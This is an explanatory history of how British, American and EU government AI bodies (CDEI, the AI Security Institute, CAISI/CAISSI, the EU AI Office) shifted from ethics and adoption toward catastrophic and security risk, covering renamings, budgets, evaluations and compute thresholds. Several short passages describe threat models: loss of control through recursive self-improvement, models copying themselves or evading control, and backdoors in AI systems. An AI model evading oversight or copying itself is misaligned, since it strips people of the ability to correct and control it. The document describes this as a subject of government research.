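# How government AI units moved from ethics and adoption to catastrophic risk, 2017 to 2026

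## Background: what these units are and how they framed AI

Since 2017 governments have set up units to advise on artificial intelligence, promote its use, test it or regulate it. The worries behind them differ widely. In 2018 the British government asked a new body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), to advise on the ethics of data and AI. In November 2026 the directors of another British body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They believed, though with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

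We can't tell from those two dates whether concern about catastrophic risk replaced the British government's earlier focus on ethics and adoption or was added to it. CDEI and AISI did different jobs, and for a time Britain had both. To answer the question, we need to look at what kind of problem each unit considered AI to be and what it had the power to make others do.

### Four framings of one chatbot

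A framing is the kind of problem officials take AI to be. Suppose a city council puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about housing benefit, using a model rented from a large AI company. Officials with different framings would ask different questions about it.

The ethics framing focuses on fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability in AI systems already in use. An official using this framing would ask, for example, whether a chatbot gives worse answers to people who write poor English. *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, set six themes for CDEI's work: targeting, fairness, transparency, liability, data access and intellectual property. All six concern what organisations were already doing with data and algorithms.

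Under the adoption framing, AI is an economic opportunity, and government's task is to spread its use and build trust in it. An official who takes this view asks what is stopping more councils from using AI. This framing often appears alongside the ethics framing. CDEI had both "ethics" and "innovation" in its name, and the department called the two "mutually supporting objectives" because it thought clear ethical rules give firms the confidence to build things.

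The catastrophic-risk framing treats AI as a possible cause of mass harm, through misuse for weapons or cyberattack or through loss of human control. Here the official mostly ignores the council's website and examines the underlying model, for example to see whether it could talk an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes one route to loss of control in its *Technical primer*. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next models, so better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If that loop came to need no people, it would be what researchers call recursive self-improvement. AISI's staff worry that progress could then outrun the work of measuring capabilities and building safeguards, and that each generation of AI would do more to shape the next. They also note that progress could slow down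 for other reasons.

Last, the security framing treats AI risk as a matter of national security and crime. For the chatbot, one concern would be whether a hostile state could use it to reach residents' records. The clearest official example of this framing is the US testing unit, which sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST says the unit focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and looks for backdoors (hidden ways in) in adversaries' AI systems.

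Security and catastrophic risk overlap heavily. A test of whether a model helps someone make a chemical weapon belongs to both, while the question about poor English falls mostly outside both. They differ over loss of control, which is not on CAISI's list, although the words "such as" allow for risks the list doesn't name. The AI Security Institute, despite its name, does study whether models can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them.

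These labels fit particular tasks and statements better than whole units, because officials rarely keep to one framing for long. In March 2026 a British technology minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that AISI works with the national security community to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth". His statement combines security and adoption, though AISI is best known for studying catastrophic risk. AISI itself has argued that government must address security risks to "build public trust and ensure safe adoption".

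### What each kind of body can compel

Advisory councils and centres give ministers their opinion. Britain's AI Council and CDEI were both bodies of this kind. CDEI's three functions were to spot gaps in regulation, set out good practice and recommend action. It could not make companies answer questions. It had no power even to request information, though some people who replied to the government's consultation suggested giving it one. Its chair also had to agree each year's work programme with the secretary of state, so it was not fully free to choose its own subjects.

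A policy office, such as Britain's Office for Artificial Intelligence, is part of a government department and drafts strategy. Its officials have no more power over companies than an advisory council, but they work for people who can bring a bill to Parliament or change what the government buys.

Standards agencies work on measurement. NIST does research, develops tests, writes guidelines and helps industry draw up voluntary standards. A company is free to ignore the guidelines and standards unless a law or a customer's contract requires it to follow them.

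AISI and CAISSI test AI systems and report what they find, but both depend on developers' consent. AISI gets models before their release because developers choose to hand them over, and CAISSI signs what NIST calls "voluntary agreements". In August 2026, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration had not published it. In Britain, a parliamentary committee wrote to ministers after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The letter, which the UK Parliament published, asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and how confident ministers were in the testing that developers do before release.

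Only a regulator can compel companies to comply. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, described its job as including "appropriate action where the law is broken" and welcomed the government's assurance that CDEI would not regulate (ICO, 2018). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, draws a comparison with the US road-safety agency, which crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and then sets national standards that manufacturers must meet. CAISI can run similar tests on AI models if developers give it access, but it can't set binding standards.

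Some units fit more than one category. CAISI is a testing institute inside a standards agency. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, so it can both commission tests and enforce a law.

### What to check when a unit changes its name

Several of these bodies have been renamed once or twice. A new name may reflect a major change in a body or no change at all, and its mandate, staff, budget and legal powers show which.

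A unit's mandate is its written list of tasks, and it is useful to compare the old list with the new one. NIST (2025) announced in June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and research on "commercial AI systems". In autumn 2026 CAISI became CAISSI, which kept the sentence about the point of contact but replaced "AI" with "SI".

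That second change was almost entirely a change of name. It followed an order of 29 September 2026, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as replacing the term "artificial intelligence" across the government. In *AI by any other name?*, the privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey pointed out that the order did not change existing legal definitions. NIST retitled a topic page dating from 2017 as *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still links to the agency's "AI Risk Management Framework". Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies had not made even this kind of change by December.

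Staff matter because testing a frontier model takes unusual skills. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, many of them from AI companies and universities. A unit of lawyers and economists could have the same name and mandate but be unable to run the tests. A body can also lose people while keeping its name. CDEI's advisory board closed on 9 September 2023, according to a notice on the board's old terms of reference (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2018).

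Budgets mislead more often than anything else on the list, because governments like to announce multi-year totals. Suppose two invented countries, Northland and Southland, each fund an institute. Northland announces £90 million over three years, and Southland announces £40 million a year. Northland's budget looks more than twice as large, but it comes to only £30 million a year. If Northland then renews its institute at £35 million a year, a careless reader might report a cut from £90 million to £35 million, when the annual budget has risen by a sixth.

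Funding announcements may give neither the years covered nor how the money is split. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), said that the British budget had put "another £500 million" behind testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, without giving AISI's share. Comparable annual figures do exist for both testing institutes. AISI gives its own funding as £66 million per financial year, and the Associated Press put CAISI's at $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

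A unit's legal powers depend on whether it has a statutory footing, meaning duties and powers set in law that a minister cannot remove by decision alone. CDEI began on what the government called an "interim footing", with a statute to follow at "the earliest appropriate opportunity". Ministers can change or close a unit without a statutory footing whenever they choose.

### Frontier models, tests and the compute threshold

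Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can drop out of the category within a year as more capable ones are released.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or whom it harms. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023 in areas it calls "critical to national security and public safety", according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In a simple evaluation of hacking ability, testers might build a program with a known flaw, give the model the tools a human attacker would have, let it try many times and count how often it gets in. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, through a partnership with CAISSI. It is meant to help agencies judge how risky a model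 is in that field, FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

A high score doesn't by itself show danger, because the same information may be available through a web search. The idea of uplift accounts for this. It means how much a model helps a person do something harmful, beyond what that person could do without it. In a hypothetical study, 200 volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task, half with a web browser and half with a browser and the model. If 12 in the browser group and 30 in the model group succeed, the uplift is 18 percentage points. If 29 succeed with the browser alone and 30 still succeed with the model, the uplift is one point. Agreed methods for such studies are still being developed. NIST's draft guide to evaluating uplift is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

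Pre-deployment testing means testing a model with its developer's cooperation before its public release, when the developer can still fix a fault or delay the launch. A government can test an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, without anyone's permission, but usually only after release. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, the Chinese company Z.ai had already put the model's weights online, on 16 June 2026, and no one could withdraw them.

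A law covering "the most capable models" would be hard to apply because people could dispute which models those are, so the EU's AI Act also uses a number based on training compute. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. It measures the amount of work done, not the speed of the computer.

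*Article 51* of the EU AI Act places general-purpose AI models with "high impact capabilities" in a stricter class, models "with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about twelve days to do this at full speed, or about a month at the 40% or so that large training runs might achieve. The European Commission put the cost of training at this scale in the tens of millions.

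Developers can estimate the figure before they start. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. With 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, C comes to 9 × 10²⁴, just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens it comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the presumption applies.

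That predictability is the main attraction of a compute threshold, because a company and a regulator can both calculate the compute before there is a model to evaluate. The weakness is that compute is only a proxy for capability. As methods improve, developers get more capability from the same compute, so a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover. It also covers more ordinary models as chips get cheaper. The Act therefore requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to keep up with "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", according to *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the text. The Commission can also decide to put a model below the threshold into the stricter class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

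### The main bodies and their names

AISI's starting date below is the date of its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The announcement date for the American institute comes from an online reference work, EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. The AI Security Institute announced closer work with its Australian counterpart in May 2026, so the Australian body existed by then.

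| Where | Names and dates | Kind of body | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2018), later the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit | Advisory | Advice on governing data and AI |
| UK | Office for Artificial Intelligence (2018) | Policy office | AI strategy across departments |
| UK | AI Council (2018) | Advisory | Outside experts' advice to ministers |
| UK | AI Safety Institute (November 2023), AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Testing institute | Evaluation of frontier models |
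| US | NIST (AI topic page from 2017) | Standards agency | Measurement, guidelines, voluntary standards |
| US | AI Safety Institute (November 2023), CAISI (June 2025), CAISSI (autumn 2026) | Testing institute within NIST | Voluntary testing, mainly for security risks |
| EU | High-Level Expert Group on AI (2018) | Advisory | Ethics guidelines |
| EU | AI Office (2024) | Regulator within the Commission | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
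| Japan | AI Safety Institute (2024) | Testing institute | Evaluation methods and guidance |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute (2024) | Testing institute | Research on advanced AI risks |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute (by May 2026) | Testing institute | Work on AI safety, partly with AISI |

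## The UK's first AI bodies, 2017 to 2024

Britain's first AI bodies grew out of a plan for the economy. In March 2017 the government announced a review of how to grow the country's AI industry, led by Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, chief executive of BenevolentTech. When they reported that October, the UK government (2017) presented their work as advice on how to "stay ahead of the competition" and extend AI to more of the economy, such as hospital scheduling and self-driving cars for hire. Hall and Pesenti predicted that AI could add £630 billion to the economy by 2035, according to Research Live's *Government review outlines plan for UK to become AI 'world leader'*.

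*Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK*, a review published in 2017, made 18 recommendations. Several concerned research, including one to turn the Alan Turing Institute, then limited to five universities, into a national institute for AI. Others concerned the adoption of AI, which the government called "uptake", and one of these led to the AI Council.

The ethics body had a different origin. In the November 2017 Budget, the chancellor promised money for what became the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). The idea came from a manifesto commitment on data ethics and wider calls for a new data governance body, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018). Also in November 2017, the government's Industrial Strategy set the aim of making Britain a global centre for AI innovation. In April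 2018, the government and the AI industry agreed a "Sector Deal" with up to £0.95 billion of support for research, data sharing, skills and recruitment.

By June 2018 DCMS was presenting the Office for AI, the AI Council and CDEI as a set. Only CDEI had ethics as a main purpose. Adoption was an aim from the start and received most of the money.

### What the three bodies did

The Office for AI was a team of civil servants shared by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. DCMS described its mission as driving "responsible and innovative uptake" of AI. The office carried out the Sector Deal, coordinated AI policy across departments and acted as secretariat to the AI Council. It reported to directors in both departments and answered to both secretaries of state, so it had no single minister to argue for it.

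The government announced the AI Council in 2018 and set it up in 2019. Its members came from companies, universities and the public sector, and met every three months. Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of CognitionX, chaired it. In January 2021 the council published a roadmap with 16 recommendations on research, skills and diversity, data and public trust, and adoption, according to Digital Watch's *UK AI Council publishes AI Roadmap*. Its central request was for a national AI strategy. Ministers agreed to write one, according to the UK government's *New strategy to unleash the transformational power of Artificial Intelligence*.

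CDEI was formally an advisory committee of DCMS. The department's civil servants staffed it, and Roger Taylor was its first chair. The government first asked it to examine how organisations use data to shape what people see online, and bias in algorithmic decisions. In the 2018 consultation, some businesses said the plans leaned too far towards ethics, while charities and academics worried that a centre with close links to industry wouldn't be able to challenge unethical practice. CDEI's dependence on ministers turned out to matter more than its links to business.

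It is hard to say how much these bodies cost. When asked for the Office for AI's budget for the coming year, the science minister George Freeman gave no figure because departmental planning was still under way (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). The Sector Deal total covered the whole industry, so it doesn't show what the bodies themselves cost. Respondents to the consultation described a "modest budget" for CDEI's set-up phase. CDEI's staff numbers are available only for its last full year. It had 31 people in post in March 2024 and was recruiting eight more, according to *Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024), Parallel Parliament's copy of a minister's written answer. A later answer gave a figure of about 32.9 full-time equivalents at the end of that financial year.

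### The promise of independence

In June 2018 DCMS said it would seek a statutory footing for CDEI "as soon as possible" and called this critical to the centre's independence and authority. Most people who commented supported the idea, though many wanted a trial period first so that the centre's functions could settle. The government agreed to wait and promised that, in the meantime, it would answer CDEI's main recommendations within six months and lay the centre's annual report before Parliament.

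The legislation never came. In The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, a former senior CDEI official said staff had assumed CDEI would get a statutory footing or some other status at arm's length from ministers. The official said that by the time CDEI was on its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". The Office for AI had similar trouble, with white papers "delayed and delayed and delayed".

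In 2023 the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) fully absorbed CDEI. This reduced the centre's independence less than it might seem, because its staff had always been civil servants and its chair had always needed a minister's agreement to the work programme. But it ended the prospect of CDEI criticising government from outside.

The centre's work had also been changing. DCMS appointed a new advisory board in 2021, and the centre announced on its blog (later renamed after the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit) that it would concentrate on "enabling trustworthy innovation in the real-world". Minutes from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation show that the board in October 2021 included Rumman Chowdhury, a researcher on algorithmic bias, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Edwina Dunn was interim chair. By March 2023, the interim chair was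 Neil Lawrence, a professor at Cambridge, and the executive director was Felicity Burch (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023).

### Assurance and transparency

Two policy products came out of this more practical period. The first was a roadmap for AI assurance, which means the audits, impact assessments and certification used to show that a deployed system is trustworthy.

CDEI's roadmap set out what had to be done to build a market for outside audits of AI systems, and who should do it. For example, an employer buying software that ranks job applicants can't easily tell whether it is fair, and the seller has an incentive to say it is. An outside auditor could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, compare the rankings, and certify the software if the gap stays below an agreed limit. This requires auditors who know how to run the test, an agreed limit, and customers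 who ask for the certificate.

AI assurance was modelled on accountancy, which was part of its appeal. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) argued that assurance would probably become a significant industry in its own right, and that Britain could excel in it because of its strength in legal and professional services. Assurance therefore served both ethics and adoption. CDEI was spending more of its time making tools, but it continued to work on ethics. By September 2023 it had produced a second edition of its catalogue of assurance techniques, was updating its guidance on AI in recruitment, and was about to open the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition for ways to tackle bias and discrimination in AI systems.

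The second product was the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which gives public bodies a common way to publish information about the algorithmic tools they use in decisions affecting the public. A government commission on race had asked for a mandatory duty of transparency on public bodies whose algorithms affect significant decisions about individuals, but ministers chose to develop a standard instead. The Central Digital and Data Office, a team in the Cabinet Office, published it, and CDEI helped develop it and promote it to local councils.

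Few public bodies adopted the transparency standard at first. A former CDEI board member told The Record in 2023 that central government had not adopted it extensively, and said they were "surprised and disappointed" that ministers hadn't promoted it in their AI white paper that year. The transparency work was already short of political backing in early 2023, before the government had a frontier AI unit whose focus on catastrophic risk could have pushed ethics aside.

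### A sentence about artificial general intelligence

The same 2021 strategy contains an early official statement of concern about catastrophic risk. The government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes such a system would bring to Britain and the world. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a hypothetical system that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and a "non-aligned" one would pursue aims that conflict with human interests.

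Elsewhere in the strategy ministers were clear about priorities. Their "first focus" was on the economic and social effects of systems that already existed. They did attach some tasks to the longer-term worry:

- The Office for AI was to coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks, including whether government had enough technical expertise.
- Officials were to work with national security, defence and leading researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks".
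- Within six months, government was to set up "horizon scanning functions", teams that watch for distant developments, to improve its awareness of AI safety.

None of these tasks came with a sum of money. The government put its total investment in AI since 2014 at more than £2.3 billion, including over £372 million in AI companies, £250 million for AI in the health service, £250 million for connected and self-driving vehicles, and smaller amounts for doctoral training and fellowships. None of the examples it gave was for research on AGI risk.

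Ten months later, the UK government reported on its progress in *National AI Strategy: AI Action Plan* (2022). The plan listed the assurance roadmap, the transparency standard and £8.5 million for research on AI ethics and regulation, but nothing on AGI, catastrophic risk or horizon scanning. In a written answer to Parliament after October 2022, the government was still promising to "look for ways to ensure effective horizon scanning".

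The security agencies may have done some work, but they don't publish progress reports of this kind. The public record shows no budget for acting on the sentence about AGI, and no named team beyond the Office for AI. By contrast, the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, first called the Foundation Model Taskforce, had £100 million by September 2023.

### How the bodies ended

The taskforce and the AI Safety Summit, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was to host in November 2023, soon drew on CDEI's staff. When CDEI's advisory board met for the last time, on 5 September 2023, CDEI was helping to prepare for the summit. It was also leading the government's reply to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and designing the Manchester Prize, a yearly £1 million award for AI. The board worried about staffing for algorithmic transparency given the "ongoing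 AI Summit and Taskforce surge", according to the meeting's minutes (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023).

The board's members also objected that the word "safety" was ambiguous. CDEI's staff explained that the taskforce and the summit used it to mean long-term risks from frontier AI. The board told the visiting minister, John Whittingdale, that this framing could be divisive and that members were concerned about support for CDEI's work "amidst competing priorities on AI". These minutes are the best direct evidence that the new agenda took staff time and attention from the old one, though they don't give the number of people who moved or for how long.

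The board closed four days later. The Record called this a sacking. Lawrence told the outlet that there had been "no conversation with me" beforehand, and another member said the board had learned around August that it would be wound up. Viscount Camrose (2023) said for the government, in the written answer *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, that members had fixed terms, which ended in September. Both accounts can be true, since the terms ran out and ministers chose not to appoint anyone else. Ministers said they would consult a wider group of experts as needed. The old members had come through the public appointments process and had published minutes, but a minister who wanted advice on a single project could now pick the adviser.

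On 6 February 2024 CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The UK government (2024) said the new name was meant to highlight the unit's role in developing tools for "responsible adoption of AI in the private and public sectors". The minister Ian Murray later said that the unit's remit had not changed with its name, although its functions had evolved since 2018 (Parallel Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, 2025). This fits the record, as the unit was already turning towards adoption by 2021.

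The same announcement ended the Office for AI as a separate brand inside DSIT, UKAuthority reported. That month DSIT had roughly 200 officials across its AI Policy Directorate and the AI Safety Institute, according to a written answer by the minister Saqib Bhatti (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Ten of them worked in a central team on AI risks. The total was about six times the size of the former CDEI, but it included people working on regulation, strategy and international relations, so it doesn't show how many staff worked on catastrophic risk.

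The government wound up the AI Council at some point after July 2022, when ministers still called working closely with it "critical".

### Where the work went

The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit lasted less than a year under that name. In January 2025 DSIT split the unit's staff and projects among three other teams (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology*, 2025). Work on public-sector AI, algorithmic transparency and privacy technology went to the Government Digital Service, which runs shared online services for departments. Assurance and the Manchester Prize went to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and researchers studying public attitudes joined a digital inclusion team.

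Ministers have described the split inconsistently. On 20 October 2025 Murray told Parliament that part of the unit's work now sat in the Government Digital Service. The next day, in another answer that Parallel Parliament reproduces, he said there was "no direct equivalence" between the unit's functions and those of the service. The unit's farewell post, which lists where its work and staff went, supports the first answer.

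In July 2026, Andy Burnham's government broke up DSIT. AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, and the Government Digital Service moved to an enlarged DCMS, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). If the transparency team moved with the service, the team is back in the department where CDEI began.

It is less clear which department will have the assurance team. The Cabinet Office did not mention it. Westminster Brief recorded that in May 2026 the technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, had listed the assurance sector, AISI and regulation as three things the government was doing for responsible AI. In August Chi Onwurah, who chairs the parliamentary committee on science and technology, said the distribution of DSIT's teams "remains unconfirmed" by ministers, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers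 on DSIT breakup* (2026). Narayan works across the Cabinet Office and the business department, as BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* noted, so the team could go to either.

| Function or body | First move | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic transparency and privacy technology | Government Digital Service, January 2025 | Service now in DCMS |
| AI assurance and the Manchester Prize | AI Opportunities Unit, January 2025 | Department unconfirmed in August |
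| Research on public attitudes | Digital inclusion team, January 2025 | Digital inclusion now in DCMS, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* |
| Office for AI's policy work | DSIT, which dropped the brand in February 2024 | AI strategy now in the Cabinet Office |
| CDEI's advisory board | Wider pool of experts, September 2023 | Stopped |
| AI Council | None recorded | Stopped |
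| Plan for a statutory ethics adviser | None | Stopped |

AISI inherited very little of this. CDEI lent staff time to the 2023 summit, but none of its teams or products went to AISI in the 2025 split. The Office for AI's 2021 task of coordinating the assessment of long-term risk did move, and by February 2024 it belonged to DSIT's central risk team and AISI. The ethics products stayed with officials whose main job was to spread the use of AI. In January 2025 the unit said that the Government Digital Service would set up a Responsible AI Advisory Panel. The panel would restore some outside advice on ethics, but without the statutory independence that ministers had promised CDEI in 2018.

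## The UK's AI Security Institute and the taskforce it grew from

AISI began in April 2023 as a taskforce whose main job was to help Britain build and use AI. Ministers renamed it three times over the next 22 months. Its purpose changed most between April and November 2023, well before ministers added "security" to its name.

### A taskforce for national capability

The government first mentioned the Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023, in an update to its foreign and defence policy review, and announced its funding on 24 April. Foundation models are AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that learn from huge amounts of data and can do many kinds of task.

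The two main aims in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* were to give Britain "sovereign" capabilities in foundation models and to spread safe and reliable models through the economy. The £100 million was for model infrastructure and public-service procurement, and ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months. The document did not mention testing models for dangerous abilities.

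The government modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought vaccines quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Like that body, the new taskforce would bring in outside experts and move faster than an ordinary team of officials. It would report directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan.

The announcement presented safety mostly as a way to get people to use AI. Donelan said that safety and reliability were the greatest capability Britain could develop, because they would give businesses and the public the trust to adopt the technology. Ministers also wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety", but they did not name weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control as risks. The only reference to national security came in a supporting quotation from Marc Warner, chief executive of the AI company Faculty. In April 2023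 the taskforce was an adoption project, and ministers justified it with the same argument about trust that they had used for CDEI five years earlier.

### The turn to frontier risk

In June 2023 ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Hogarth had warned in the Financial Times that April about a race to build "God-like AI", so his appointment was a sign of change. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth linked the job to the coming global summit on AI safety. Sunak still put economic growth and better public services first, before mentioning the duty to develop AI safely.

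By September the order had reversed. Hogarth's first progress report renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce and described its task as building a research team inside government that could evaluate risks from the most capable models. For example, Hogarth wrote, a model that gets better at writing software could make cyberattacks worse, and one that gets better at biology could make biological threats worse. Hogarth argued that companies shouldn't be left to judge their own models, so a neutral third party had to develop the tests.

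The taskforce's new advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, the deputy national security adviser, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. The security services therefore had a formal place in the organisation 17 months before it was renamed in 2025.

In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and ministers formally split the mixed mission it had been given in April. The institute took on safety research and evaluation, while DSIT continued to look for new uses for AI in public services and strengthen national capability as part of its ordinary policy work.

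In the founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It called the institute the first state-backed organisation to focus on advanced AI safety for the public interest. It also quoted I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, on the value of sometimes taking science fiction seriously. Two years earlier, the national AI strategy had expressed concern about artificial general intelligence in a single sentence and set a few tasks on it without funding them.

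But the institute's remit was wider than the taskforce's had been in September. When Sunak launched it, the government said the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The founding paper listed AI's effects on society as a subject for evaluation. It also said the institute would not be a regulator and would not certify any system as safe.

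### The 2025 renaming

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

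AISI gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, to research how offenders use AI. AISI would also work more closely with three security bodies: the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm; the National Cyber Security Centre; and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership on AI and national security. Fraud and child abuse images are serious crimes, but they aren't catastrophic risks in the sense of the 2023 papers, so ministers were widening the remit to cover more crime even as they narrowed it elsewhere.

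| Name | Stated purpose | Risks named at the time | Reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Taskforce, April 2023 | National capability and adoption of safe, reliable models | None specific | Prime minister and technology secretary |
| Frontier AI Taskforce, September 2023 | A government research team to evaluate frontier risks | Cyberattack, biological threats | Prime minister and technology secretary |
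| AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | To minimise surprise from advances in AI | Misuse, loss of control, bias, misinformation | Technology secretary, through DSIT |
| AI Security Institute, February 2025 | To understand the most serious risks, with a security focus | Weapons, cyberattack, fraud, child sexual abuse | Technology secretary, then the Cabinet Office from July 2026 |

Critics saw the renaming as a retreat. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly removed bias from AISI's scope. Birtwistle also thought it was unclear whether ministers still had a plan for harms they had promised to address through AISI.

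The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, replied that the institute had always focused on extreme risk. On this view, the new name was more accurate and the change removed nothing important. Hogarth also said that the institute had focused on security from the start, and Kyle said that its work wouldn't change.

The Center for Data Innovation is right about where most of the effort went. Hogarth's examples in September 2023 were cyberattack and biology, and intelligence officials were already advising the taskforce. But "always" is too strong, because the institute did a small amount of work on bias before the renaming ended it. The government listed bias among the institute's subjects when it launched, and the institute's first published findings, in February 2024, included biased output from image generators.

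Birtwistle's question was harder to dismiss because DSIT had broken up CDEI's successor only a month before it told AISI not to focus on bias. Work on algorithmic transparency and AI assurance continued elsewhere, but that is not the same as having a team of scientists test the newest models for unfairness.

AISI's work still extends beyond security. It lists "Human Influence" and "Societal Resilience" among its research areas. Staff working on human influence study how AI could change people's views or reduce their autonomy, which is close to some of the social harms in the 2023 launch. Although the February announcement put weapons and crime first, AISI also continued its work on loss of control, including research on alignment (whether AI systems reliably behave as intended) and control (how to oversee systems that don't).

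### Recruitment and leaders

Hogarth reported that when he arrived in June 2023, the department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher. The taskforce could not have tested much with one researcher. It needed people who had trained or attacked large models, and most of them worked for AI companies at salaries far above civil-service rates.

In job advertisements from 2024 and 2025, AISI added a "technical talent allowance" to the normal civil-service salary, which let it pay more without changing the official grade. At the top research grade, a £76,230 allowance on top of a £68,770 base salary more than doubled the pay, to £145,000. Leading AI companies could still pay several times as much, so AISI also had to attract candidates with the work itself.

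AISI describes itself as designed "like a startup in the government", and it offers its researchers some unusual advantages. They see leading models before the public does and have priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. They can also bring in outsiders through more than £15 million in grants, which is quicker than hiring them all.

By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff in London, about as many people as CDEI's successor employed in total, and it planned to open an office in San Francisco, close to several of the companies whose models it tests. AISI's technical staff then grew past 100, while CDEI's successor disappeared. This was not a direct transfer of posts, since the two units needed different skills, but the government clearly chose to build up AISI rather than the older unit.

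Hogarth has chaired the body under all four names. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had led teams at AI companies, and Adam Beaumont, an interim director, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, was AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time. Her two roles gave AISI direct access to Downing Street, which CDEI never had, even though AISI formally sat in DSIT.

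Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung also became security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, which is separate from the 2023 taskforce that became AISI. By November, Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, and Nate Burnikell were AISI's two directors.

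### The budget

AISI's funding is hard to track year by year because ministers have announced only one amount with a clear period, £66 million.

| When | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
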